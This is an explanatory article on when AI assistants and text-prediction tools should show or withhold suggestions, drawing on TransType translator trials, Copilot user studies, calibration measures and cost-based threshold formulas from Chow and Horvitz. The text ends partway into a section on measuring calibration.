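# When an AI assistant should withhold a suggestion: confidence, costs and length

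## What it means for an assistant to withhold a suggestion

A suggestion is text that a program offers for a person to use or refuse, such as the next words of a translation, the next lines of code, or the answer to a question. A program withholds a suggestion, or abstains, when it could produce one but offers nothing or replies "I don't know". Designers of phone keyboards, code editors and chatbots all have to weigh the attention that any suggestion takes, good or bad, against the help the user would lose without it. An early example is a tool for translators, whose use researchers recorded keystroke by keystroke.

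### The TransType trial

TransType was a text editor that researchers at the Université de Montréal built for professional translators. The translator read an English sentence in the top half of the screen and typed the French in the bottom half. After each keystroke, a statistical translation model displayed a small menu of ways to finish the current word, or sometimes a longer phrase. The translator could accept one with a key or the mouse, or reject them all by continuing to type.

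*User-Friendly Text Prediction for Translators* (Foster, Langlais and Lapalme, 2002) reported that a text prediction tool could correctly anticipate over 70% of the characters in a freely typed translation, provided the text resembled its training material. But skilled translators who used the tool produced text 17% more slowly on average.

*Translators at work with TRANSTYPE* (Langlais, Loranger and Lapalme, 2002) reports a trial in which nine translators worked for five to eight minutes with suggestions off, to set a baseline, and then for 15 to 20 minutes with them on. Average output fell from 93 characters of finished text a minute to 77. Eight of the nine slowed down, while the ninth, who had the slowest baseline, nearly doubled from 28 characters a minute to 53. The average loss shrinks to 10% if one excludes the first ten minutes with the tool, when people were still learning it. Nine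 people working for about half an hour each are too small a sample to establish the size of the effect, but an earlier trial also found a slowdown. *User Interface Aspects of a Translation Typing System* (Sauvé, Langlais and Lapalme) reports a 35% drop among ten translators using a cruder version, although half of them were faster with the tool once the researchers discarded long pauses and kept only the better half of the session.

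Foster and colleagues gave two reasons for the slowdown. The first is that reading takes time, so a suggestion that is wrong, or right but too short, leaves the translator worse off. The log files support this. Translators needed about 0.65 seconds between keystrokes and about 1.4 seconds to read and accept a suggestion, so they could have typed two characters in the time it took to accept one. About half of the suggestions displayed had fewer than four characters, and many of those were probably correct but too short to be worth reading.

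The second reason is that people do not behave like the ideal user assumed in the 70% figure. They passed over correct proposals and occasionally accepted incorrect ones. Langlais and colleagues calculated that the translators could have saved up to 68% of their keystrokes by always taking the best completion offered, but they saved 31%. Often the translators do not seem to have looked at the suggestions, since in half of the cases where they did not accept one, their next action came in under 0.3 seconds. Foster and colleagues thought it understandable that people ignored the menu, given how often reading it did not help.

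The translators were poor judges of the tool's effect on their productivity. Almost all of the ten in the earlier trial believed it had made them more productive. In the later trial, two of the eight whose answers Langlais and colleagues list said it made them faster, but neither had sped up. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) describes a similar mismatch on mobile keyboards, in an experiment that showed suggestions always, never, or only above a set probability. When suggestions appeared more readily, people needed fewer keyboard actions and liked the interface better, but they were slower on average. Keystrokes saved and user satisfaction are therefore weak evidence that a suggestion was worth showing.

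These results don't show that text prediction is a bad idea in itself. Foster and colleagues responded with a predictor that proposes text only when the expected net benefit to the translator is positive, and a successor project tested longer predictions. *TransType2* (Macklovitch, 2006) reports that six translators used the new system in their own offices, with an estimated gain of 15 to 20% on non-repetitive texts. Macklovitch advised caution about this estimate because the trial was small, and none of the six translated more than 40,000 words with the system. In the last round, the gain disappeared if one counted a second unassisted session, but the team had inadvertently picked an unusually easy text for that session.

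Newer tools have a similar history. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its newer data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI and so don't take part in the experiment. These figures cover AI tools in general, so they don't separately measure the time lost to reading bad suggestions.

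### Four outcomes and who pays for them

A system can show or withhold a candidate output, and the output either would help the user or would not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | The user gets the help, less the time spent reading. | A wrong suggestion. The user pays for reading it, and for repairing it after accepting it. Anyone who relies on the user's work pays for errors that slip through. |
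| Withheld | A missed suggestion. The user does the work unaided, or goes without an answer that was available. | The user escapes a distraction or a false answer. A user who had asked for something still has to look elsewhere. |

The top row is much easier to observe than the bottom one, because a log records what a person did with a suggestion on the screen but contains no reaction to one that never appeared. An evaluator has to reconstruct the bottom row, for instance by comparing the withheld text with what the person went on to type. A builder who looks only at the log will tend to notice wrong suggestions and overlook missed ones.

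A suggestion that is only partly right counts here as wrong, though it may still be useful. Foster and colleagues give the example of a translator who has typed "On va r" and intends "On va revenir aux choses sérieuses". The system proposes "evenir à". Seven of those eight characters are correct, and a translator who accepts the suggestion still has to delete the last one.

Acceptance does not prove that a suggestion was right, either. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had 21 programmers use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, and then label recordings of their own sessions. The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, to see the code with syntax highlighting or to find out where the next lines led. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, against 18% of those they had checked before accepting. Much of the time and effort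 a wrong suggestion takes can therefore come after the user accepts it, and the acceptance rate (the share of shown suggestions that users accept) does not measure it.

### Confidence, thresholds and coverage

To choose between showing and withholding, a system needs some estimate of which outcome is coming. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its output being right. Some systems estimate the probability that the user will accept the output instead, and as the Copilot study indicates, the two can come apart. Suppose a system has produced ten suggestions, with these estimates of being right:

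| Confidence | 95% | 90% | 85% | 75% | 70% | 60% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the outputs to which it gives 70% confidence should be right. Evaluators can't judge this from a single output, so they group outputs with similar confidence. The five most confident suggestions above have an average confidence of 83%, and four are right. The other five average 37%, and two are right. This is good calibration for such a small sample.

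Discrimination is how well confidence separates right suggestions from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which pairs each right suggestion with each wrong one and gives the share of pairs in which the right one has higher confidence. For example, six right and four wrong suggestions make 24 pairs, and if the right one has higher confidence in 20 of them, the AUROC is 83%. Random confidence scores would give 50% on average.

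Calibration can be good when discrimination is poor, and the reverse. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. Its calibration is almost perfect, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to show. Halving every confidence figure in the ten suggestions produces the reverse failure. The order stays the same, so discrimination does not change, but the highest figure is now 47.5%, and a rule that shows anything above 50% would show nothing.

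Such a rule is a threshold, the confidence above which the system shows a suggestion. Ideally it sits where showing becomes better for the user than withholding. Moving it changes two quantities. Coverage is the share of occasions on which the system offers something, and selective accuracy is the share of offered outputs that are right. With the original ten figures:

| Threshold | Shown and right | Shown and wrong | Withheld and right | Withheld and wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
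|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 30% | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 60% | 83% |
| 80% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 100% |

The first increase in the threshold removes two wrong suggestions and no right ones. After that, each gain in selective accuracy also removes some right suggestions. At a threshold of 80%, the system shows no wrong suggestions but withholds half of the right ones. Raising the threshold can also lower selective accuracy. A threshold of 65% would remove one more right suggestion than a threshold of 50% and no more wrong ones, so coverage and selective accuracy would both fall.

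Coverage and selective risk, the share of offered answers that are wrong, mean little without each other. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report both in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, pointing out that a model that refuses every question avoids mistakes but provides no answers. Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage. The best row of the table depends on how harmful a wrong suggestion is relative to a missed one, and a simple formula converts that comparison into a threshold.

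### Unsolicited and requested suggestions

The prices differ most between suggestions that arrive unasked and suggestions that someone has asked for.

TransType's menus appeared without being requested, as did most of Copilot's suggestions in 2022, which came up whenever a programmer paused in typing. In this setting, withholding a suggestion barely affects the person, who carries on and usually never learns that the system had one. Showing suggestions takes more of their time. The programmers whom Mozannar and colleagues observed spent 22.4% of their session time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and accepted about a third of them. Showing suggestions too readily may also make people less receptive to later ones. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites earlier research in which developers who met over-eager completions began dismissing them without reading them,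 much as the translators seem to have done.

The burden of an unrequested suggestion also depends on when it comes. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days with an assistant that volunteered advice on code quality. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after a commit, when a programmer records a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as after they had turned down an AI edit.

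Withholding a suggestion can hinder users who are waiting for one. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent 4.2% of their time waiting for Copilot to produce something. Some had written a comment in the code to prompt a suggestion, and one labelled a stretch of the recording "I was expecting the function skeleton to show up". Such a comment is effectively a request, and a system that treats it as ordinary typing will underestimate how much staying silent hinders the programmer. Designers can also change whether a tool offers suggestions unprompted or only on request. Foster, Langlais and Lapalme, in *TransType*, a short companion paper to their analysis of the trial, considered a mode in which translators would call up predictions only when they wanted them.

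A person who has asked a question will notice if no answer comes, and will be disappointed, because they have made the effort of asking and must start again elsewhere. Withholding answers can affect many questions, and some groups of people more than others. Grimbly tested language models on the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. It found that a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its own error rate in English. The people left without answers to the rest would be those whom the models already serve worst. The 7.6% figure relies on thresholds chosen using the correct answers, so a deployed system would probably do no better.

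That result arises because the models are less accurate in the African languages and their confidence ranks answers poorly there, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.82 in English. Ranking the same answers better would raise the 7.6%, but recalibration, which adjusts the confidence figures to match observed frequencies, would not if it left the order of the answers unchanged.

### Lack of confidence and refusal

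Assistants also decline requests for reasons that have little to do with being wrong. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: the question has no good answer, the model is not confident enough in its output, or the request or response conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. The survey also includes partial abstention, as when a model says it cannot answer and then guesses.

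The first two grounds fit the table of four outcomes. If a question is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer, any definite output is unlikely to be right, and a good confidence estimate would reflect that. Refusing a harmful request is a separate problem. When someone asks for instructions to hurt people, a correct answer is more dangerous than a garbled one, so the assistant should not show an output just because it is likely enough to be right. Withholding, in the sense that matters for thresholds and coverage, concerns outputs that would benefit the user if they were right.

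## Turning costs into a threshold

To compare the help from a right suggestion with the harm from a wrong one, a builder has to express both in the same unit, such as seconds, money or points.

### The basic rule

Suppose a right suggestion gains the user *g*, a wrong one costs *c*, and silence counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the suggestion is right, the expected benefit of showing it is

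*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above zero, and showing therefore beats silence, when

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

If a wrong suggestion hurts as much as a right one helps, the threshold is 50%. If it hurts half as much, the threshold is 33%, and if it hurts four times as much, the threshold is 80%. The next table shows the ten suggestions from the earlier example scored with each of these three penalties, with one point for a right suggestion.

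| Threshold | Shown and right | Shown and wrong | Total if a wrong one costs 0.5 | Total if it costs 1 | Total if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −10 |
| 30% | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 80% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the penalty for a mistake is small, the 30% row does best, and a 33% threshold would show the same eight suggestions. When the penalty is 1 point, the 30% and 50% rows tie, because the 30% row adds one right suggestion and one wrong one. When it is 4 points, only the strictest row is clearly worthwhile.

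A threshold also implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong suggestion and the benefit of a right one. Of five suggestions with 80% confidence, about four will be right and one wrong, so withholding all five loses four right suggestions to avoid one wrong one. The loss and the benefit are equal only if a wrong suggestion is four times as bad as a right one is good. By the same arithmetic, a designer who picks 95% is treating one wrong suggestion as being as bad as losing 19 right ones.

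### When silence has a cost

When a user has asked a question, silence has a cost too. If that cost is *s*, whether or not the withheld output was right, then showing is better when *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than −*s*, which gives

*p* > (*c* − *s*) / (*g* + *c*)

For example, if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and silence scores −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 80% to 60%. If silence scores the same as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. This is the case in exams that give no marks for wrong answers or blanks, which is why some exams for language models now state a penalty for mistakes.

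The comparison already includes the help that the user loses when the system withholds a right suggestion, because showing that suggestion has a value of *g* and withholding it has a value of zero. Including this loss in *s* as well is an easy mistake that counts the same help twice. An extra penalty of *g* for each missed suggestion would lower the threshold to *c* / (2*g* + *c*). If a wrong suggestion is four times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold would fall from 80% to 67%, although nothing about the user's experience has changed. A builder can count the help as a gain when the system shows a right suggestion or as a loss when the system withholds one, but not both.

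One way to avoid the mistake is to assign a value to all four outcomes and use only the differences between showing and withholding. Let *H* be the harm prevented by withholding a wrong suggestion, and *B* the benefit lost by withholding a right one. The threshold is *H* / (*H* + *B*). When silence has a cost, *H* is *c* − *s* and *B* is *g* + *s*, which gives the formula above.

### Scoring rules with the same threshold

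Builders sometimes start from the other end. They have chosen a threshold *t* and need a scoring rule, for training or testing, under which showing pays off only above it. Two rules are common:

| Right | Wrong | Silent | Expected score for showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *t* | −*t* | 0 | *p* − *t* |
| 1 | −*t* / (1 − *t*) | 0 | (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*) |

Both expected scores are positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the two rules reward the same decisions. The second rule's scores are the first's divided by 1 − *t*. Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which option is best.

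For a threshold of 80%, the first rule scores a right suggestion 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8, while the second scores them 1 and −4. For a threshold of 25%, which the makers of the code editor Cursor chose as their target, the first rule's scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

The two rules differ when someone averages scores across several thresholds. At a threshold of 99%, the penalty for a mistake is 0.99 points under the first rule and 99 under the second, so a few mistakes at strict thresholds can outweigh everything else in the second rule's average.

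### Chow's reject option

This rule is older than text prediction. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published it in 1957 in a paper on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Printing deteriorates and electronic devices add noise, so a signal may fit two characters almost equally well. Chow's design let the machine reject such a character instead of guessing.

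Chow assigned one loss to misreading a character, a smaller one to rejecting it, and the smallest to reading it correctly. The machine rejects a character if the probability of the likeliest reading is below

(loss from misreading − loss from rejecting) / (loss from misreading − loss from reading correctly)

This is the threshold (*c* − *s*) / (*g* + *c*) in different notation, with the gain *g* written as a negative loss. Chow also proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

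The paper also covers mistakes of unequal severity. Chow pointed out that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. When severity differs, the machine needs a separate loss for each possible confusion, and it picks the option with the lowest expected loss. For an assistant, a single value of *c* averages harmless slips and serious errors. It works well only if confidence is unrelated to which kind of mistake is likely.

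*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows how to calculate the error rate from the way rejections change with the threshold. The expected number of errors is the sum of each accepted character's probability of being wrong. In the example of ten suggestions, the six above a 50% threshold have confidence figures that add up to 4.75, so the expected number of errors is 6 − 4.75 = 1.25, and the actual number was one. If the confidence figures are accurate, a builder can therefore forecast the effect of a new threshold without checking any answers.

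Chow's guarantee depends on the same condition. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that this method has advantages in classifying remote-sensing images. A code assistant might similarly need a higher threshold for a programming language in which it tends to be overconfident.

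### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An assistant that volunteers help also has to estimate whether the person wants it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies expected benefit to this problem. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can start an action. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to see a calendar or schedule a meeting. Here *p* is that probability, not the probability that the appointment LookOut drafts is correct.

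Horvitz gave a value to each of the four outcomes and drew the expected value of acting and of not acting as two straight lines, with the probability along the horizontal axis. The lines cross at the threshold. It moves when circumstances change any of the four values:

- Deep concentration on another task makes an unwanted action more costly and raises the threshold.
- A larger screen makes an unwanted window less obstructive and lowers it.
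- A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which also lowers it.

LookOut could also ask the user whether to go ahead. A question usually bothers people less than an unwanted action does, but it is less useful than simply doing what they wanted. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | The user wants the service | The user does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −2 |
| Ask | 0.7 | −0.3 |
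| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the program can't ask the user, it should act when its confidence is above 67%. With the option to ask, it should do nothing below 30%, ask between 30% and 85%, and act above 85%. It therefore asks between 30% and 67%, where it would otherwise have done nothing, and between 67% and 85%, where it would otherwise have acted.

Asking is not always worth including as an option. If a question were worth 0.5 to a user who wanted the service and −1.5 to one who did not, asking would not be the best choice at any probability. LookOut was designed to make unwanted questions less bothersome. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud, waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want the service, and then disappeared with an apologetic gesture if the user did not reply.

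### Pricing a code suggestion in seconds

For code completion, it is convenient to measure costs in time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built on Horvitz's account in *When to Show a Suggestion?* to work out when a Copilot suggestion saves a programmer time. They used the probability that the programmer will accept the suggestion, which is easier to learn from logs than the probability that the code is right.

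If the system shows nothing, the programmer writes the code unaided. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer may have to wait for it to appear, and then spends time verifying it. After accepting it, the programmer may need to edit it. After rejecting it, the programmer still has to write the code. Showing the suggestion saves time on average if the probability of acceptance is above

(verification time + latency) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

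The formula matches *c* / (*g* + *c*), where *c* is the cost of a rejected suggestion and *g* is the gain from an accepted one. The cost is the verification time plus the latency, which is the delay while the system produces the suggestion. The gain is the writing time saved, minus the editing time, the verification time and the latency. Verification and latency cancel in *g* + *c*, leaving writing time minus editing time.

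A suggestion might take 3 seconds to verify and, if accepted, 5 seconds to edit, replacing code that would take 20 seconds to write. The threshold probability of acceptance is then 3 / (20 − 5), or 20%. At that probability, the programmer spends 3 seconds verifying the suggestion, then has a 20% chance of spending 5 seconds editing it and an 80% chance of spending 20 seconds writing the code. The average total is 20 seconds, the same as without a suggestion. At a probability of 40%, the average falls to 17 seconds.

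With 1.5 seconds of latency, the threshold becomes 4.5 / 15, or 30%. Shorter suggestions can need much higher confidence. If one takes 1.5 seconds to read and would save only 2 seconds of typing, the threshold is 75% even when it needs no editing. Reading time affects short suggestions in translation in the same way.

Mozannar and colleagues count latency only when the programmer is waiting for a suggestion, since someone who keeps typing loses no time. If the system decides before it generates a suggestion, it can still spare the programmer the wait. Once the programmer has waited the 1.5 seconds, withholding the suggestion can't recover that time, so the threshold for showing it returns to 20%.

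People who are waiting for a suggestion are also more likely to accept it. In their earlier study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers accepted 58% of suggestions that appeared just after they had been waiting for one, against 31% of those that appeared after they had been writing new code. More suggestions can therefore exceed the threshold when a programmer is waiting, even if waiting raises it.

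The derivation assumes that programmers either accept or reject each suggestion. This is nearly true, since they browsed alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions in the data. It also assumes that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a rejection. Otherwise, the suggestion does not save time even when the programmer accepts it.

A third assumption, that a rejected suggestion has no effect on the writing that follows, is more doubtful. A programmer might take a useful idea from code they reject, or lose their train of thought. To account for this, one can add any extra writing time caused by the rejected suggestion to the top of the fraction. In the example without latency, a distraction that lengthens the writing from 20 seconds to 22 raises the threshold from 20% to 29%, while an idea that shortens it to 18 seconds lowers the threshold to 8%. A two-second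 effect in either direction is therefore enough to change many decisions, and it would be hard to detect in a log.

### How well the costs can be measured

The formula needs three durations besides latency, but a builder can't measure all of them on a single suggestion. If the programmer accepts it, the builder can't measure how long writing the code would have taken after a rejection, or, if the programmer rejects it, how long editing it would have taken. The builder has to estimate the missing duration from other suggestions, which may differ in ways that affect the estimate. For example, programmers probably accept suggestions more often when the code is routine, and routine code is also quicker to write.

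Logs give only a rough measure of the time spent on verification. They record when a suggestion appears and when the programmer accepts or rejects it, but the programmer may think about something else in between, and may go on checking after accepting. The recordings that the 21 programmers labelled capture this time more fully.

| Activity | Share of session time |
|---|---|
| Verifying suggestions | 22.4% |
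| Editing the last suggestion | 11.9% |
| Writing prompts to get suggestions | 11.6% |
| Waiting for suggestions | 4.2% |
| Accepting suggestions to check later | 1.4% |

Together these activities took up about half of the average session. Time spent on verification varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and verification was the most time-consuming activity for only six of the 21. Eleven participants had never used Copilot before, and everyone worked on set tasks that took about 12 minutes on average, so experienced users doing their own work may spend their time differently. The study also had no group working without Copilot, so it didn't measure how long people would have taken to write the same code alone.

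Still, it showed that a simple log can omit much of the time programmers spend checking suggestions. When programmers accepted a suggestion before checking it, they decided an average of 3.25 seconds after it appeared. Including their later checking raised the average to 15.21 seconds, although the median was only 6.48, so a few long checks account for much of the increase. Even when they checked a suggestion before accepting it, they went back to it 19% of the time, which raised the average from 3.96 seconds to 7.03.

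Checking a suggestion after accepting it reduces the time the suggestion saves, so it has a large effect on the threshold. In the worked example, 3 seconds of later checking raise the threshold from 20% to 25%, and 12 seconds raise it to 100%, at which point showing the suggestion cannot save time on average. The example probably overstates the problem, since code that needs a long check may also take a long time to write. But a builder who counts only the time before acceptance will set the threshold too low.

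Averages are of limited use because the formula needs the costs of the particular suggestion on the screen. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict verification times from the code and the suggestion, using logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Their best model explained 13% of the variation in those times (R² = 0.13), which was not much better than guessing the median every time. They suspected that the times were too variable and depended on things the logs did not record. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict, and did not use the full formula in their system.

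They fell back on predicting acceptance alone. If a builder knows the true threshold is never below, say, 5%, any suggestion with less than a 5% chance of acceptance is safe to hide. This rule avoids hiding suggestions that would have saved time, but it still shows many unhelpful ones, because the true threshold is often higher than the minimum.

Rough estimates can still be good enough. The expected benefit of showing a suggestion equals (*g* + *c*) × (*p* − *t*), so the decision to show or withhold it matters little when *p* is close to *t*. Suppose the true threshold in the worked example is 30% but the builder has set it at 20%. Showing a suggestion with a 25% chance of acceptance then wastes 0.75 seconds on average. An error of a second or two in the verification time is therefore tolerable for a single suggestion, though it adds up over hundreds a day. Leaving out a rare but very large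 cost is more dangerous.

### Costs that timing misses

The time formula's most obvious omission is the harm from subtle errors that the programmer accepts. The formula treats acceptance as success, so a suggestion that looks right but contains a security flaw counts as a gain. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledged that time is an incomplete measure and that their study did not measure such longer-term harms. Six of the 21 programmers were concerned about the quality of their code when using Copilot, and one worried that "bugs can sneak-in and go unnoticed".

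Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh the time saved. Suppose one accepted suggestion in 100 introduces a bug that takes ten minutes to fix. That adds an average of 6 seconds to each acceptance and raises the threshold in the worked example from 20% to 33%. If five in 100 do so, the average loss is 30 seconds, twice the 15 seconds that acceptance saves. Showing the suggestion would then not be justified however likely the user is to accept it, because the harm comes from accepting it. People also write bugs unaided, so only the additional ones should count. Where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, the system needs to estimate whether the output is right, not only whether the user will accept it.

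Lost trust is harder to measure than lost time. The formula treats each suggestion separately, but if bad suggestions lead people to ignore the menu, as seems to have happened with TransType, a wrong suggestion also reduces the value of later ones. This is a reason to set the threshold higher than the lost time alone would justify, although none of these studies measured how much higher it should be.

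An interruption can also last longer than the suggestion stays on the screen. Programmers in the Copilot study accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions that appeared while they were writing a prompt, and Mozannar and colleagues concluded that Copilot was interrupting them unnecessarily. In the later paper, the acceptance model gave low scores to completions of half-typed words, such as the end of "diagonal". Mozannar and colleagues suggested that these completions may distract a programmer who already knows what to type, and that the distraction may outweigh the few keystrokes saved.

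Timing can also miss benefits. Fourteen of the 21 programmers agreed that Copilot helped them stay in flow and spend less time searching for information. One said it was like searching the web, except that the code appeared in the editor. The writing time in the formula should include any searching the programmer would otherwise do. A builder who counts only typing time will set the threshold too high for unfamiliar tasks.

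### Who should set the threshold

Users know things about these costs that a designer cannot, such as whether they are in a hurry and how much a mistake would matter in their work. But they rarely see what the system has withheld, and the TransType translators were poor judges of whether the tool was helping them. Designers can compare results across thousands of people, but a threshold based on the average may suit few of them. Errors can also harm other people, such as a customer who relies on software containing a bug that a programmer accepted from the assistant. So it makes sense for the designer to set a default threshold from measured costs and let users adjust it, but not below a minimum where errors would harm other people.

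LookOut let users set its thresholds in two ways. They could state how good or bad each outcome was and have the program calculate the thresholds, or they could set the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Horvitz noted that thresholds chosen directly still imply a set of costs. It may be easier to ask people for those costs than for a probability. A user who would give up three good suggestions to avoid one bad one needs a threshold of 75%, and in general, giving up *n* good suggestions to avoid one bad one implies a threshold of *n* / (*n* + 1). This is only useful if the system is well calibrated, because otherwise a setting of 75% may behave like 50% or 90%.

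The exact threshold matters less if users can easily overrule it. Mozannar and colleagues recommended a keyboard shortcut that reveals a hidden suggestion. This reduces the loss from withholding, and so justifies a higher threshold. If a wrong suggestion hurts as much as a right one helps, and users recover half of the lost help with the shortcut, the threshold rises from 50% to 67%. But users will press the shortcut only if they suspect that a suggestion is hidden. In its manual mode, LookOut could put a small red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted, and users could hover over the icon to see what it would have done.

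## Estimating the chance that a suggestion is right

To apply a threshold, a system needs to estimate the probability that a suggestion is right. It can get an estimate from the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words, from agreement among repeated answers, from the model's own estimate when asked, or from a separate model trained on what happened to earlier suggestions.

### Sources of confidence

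A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output. Ten tokens at 95% each give 60%, and 40 give 13%, so long outputs score low even when each token was nearly certain. Developers often use the average probability per token instead. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but many commercial services don't reveal them.

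Token probabilities measure how likely a wording is, not how likely it is to be true. If a model is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It is Paris", each wording gets about half the probability, though both are right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons at length before answering typically commits to an answer during its reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final answer's tokens. A variant called P(True) shows the model a finished answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the estimate.

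To measure agreement, a system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. The system can count differently worded answers as matching if it can recognise that they are equivalent, which is easy for a number but hard for a page of code. This method takes several times as much computing as generating one answer, and it can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

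Training can also raise agreement without making the answers better. Puri, Damani and colleagues note in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) that reinforcement learning often leads a model to repeat one dominant answer even when others are plausible. Agreement can depend on how the question is phrased too. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 2, an older model, was more sensitive to rewording than the version without chat training. A model may therefore give ten matching answers to one phrasing and a different answer to another.

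Asking the model to state its confidence works with any model, and users can read the result. But the stated figure changes with the wording of the request, and a model may state a low figure and answer anyway. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that stated confidence also mixes the ability to have information about one's own uncertainty with the ability to express it accurately.

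A separate model can use information that the language model lacks, such as whether the programmer rejected the last five suggestions. It needs a large record of past outcomes to train on, and it learns to predict correctness if that record contains test results, or acceptance if it contains keystrokes.

### Correct is not the same as accepted

A suggestion that finishes a half-typed word, such as "diagonal", can be right even when the programmer is unlikely to accept it. Mozannar and colleagues' acceptance model also gave low scores to single punctuation marks, which programmers may not notice.

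Programmers can also accept suggestions that are incorrect. A function that averages a list of numbers might work for every list except an empty one. It looks fine at a glance, so the programmer accepts it, and the program crashes weeks later. An assistant that accurately estimated correctness would favour showing the end of "diagonal" and hiding the faulty function, while one that accurately estimated acceptance would favour the reverse.

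Acceptance also depends on facts that have little to do with the code. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Their predictor's most useful inputs were the code editor's version and the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted. The predictor was 97.3% accurate on the original data and 92.2% accurate on a balanced set. They also asked a language model whether the developer would accept each suggestion. The improvement they report over that method implies that it was right about 49% of the time on the balanced set, which is no better than chance if half of those suggestions were accepted. The editor version may partly reflect which language model the company was using at the time, so the predictor's accuracy could fall after an upgrade.

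### The acceptance predictor built on Copilot logs

Mozannar and colleagues trained their predictor on two weeks of their Microsoft logs, which covered 168,807 displayed suggestions. Its inputs included the surrounding code, the suggestion and its length, Copilot's confidence, and the programmer's last five actions. The results date from 2022 to 2024 and concern the August 2022 version of Copilot.

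| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the suggestion | 0.631 |
| Copilot's confidence and the suggestion's length only | 0.71 |
| Everything, tested on new programmers | 0.780 |
| Everything plus the programmer's identity, tested on new sessions | 0.795 |

Most of the predictor's ability to discriminate came from the suggestion itself, so a system that decides before generating one has much less information. A good part of the full performance was possible with two simple inputs, and knowing who the programmer was added only a little. The AUROC was 0.69 with 1% of the training data and 0.75 with 25%, so more data helped, but at a diminishing rate.

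Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion. When tested on new programmers, the model was right 81.1% of the time, but the programmers rejected most suggestions, so always predicting rejection would have been right 78.9% of the time. AUROC doesn't reward always predicting the same outcome.

The logs also lack information about what the programmer was doing or thinking. Mozannar and colleagues tested how much this matters using 1,096 suggestions from the 21 programmers who had labelled recordings of their own sessions with 12 activities, such as waiting for a suggestion or writing new code. Adding the labels raised a predictor's accuracy from 61.9% to 83.6% on programmers it had not trained on. Personalisation gave a much smaller gain, although that experiment used different data and measures. The programmers chose the labels afterwards,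 when they could see what they had done with each suggestion, so hindsight may account for some of the gain. An editor can't observe these states directly but could infer some of them, for instance from a pause after a comment.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator groups outputs by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of outputs that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

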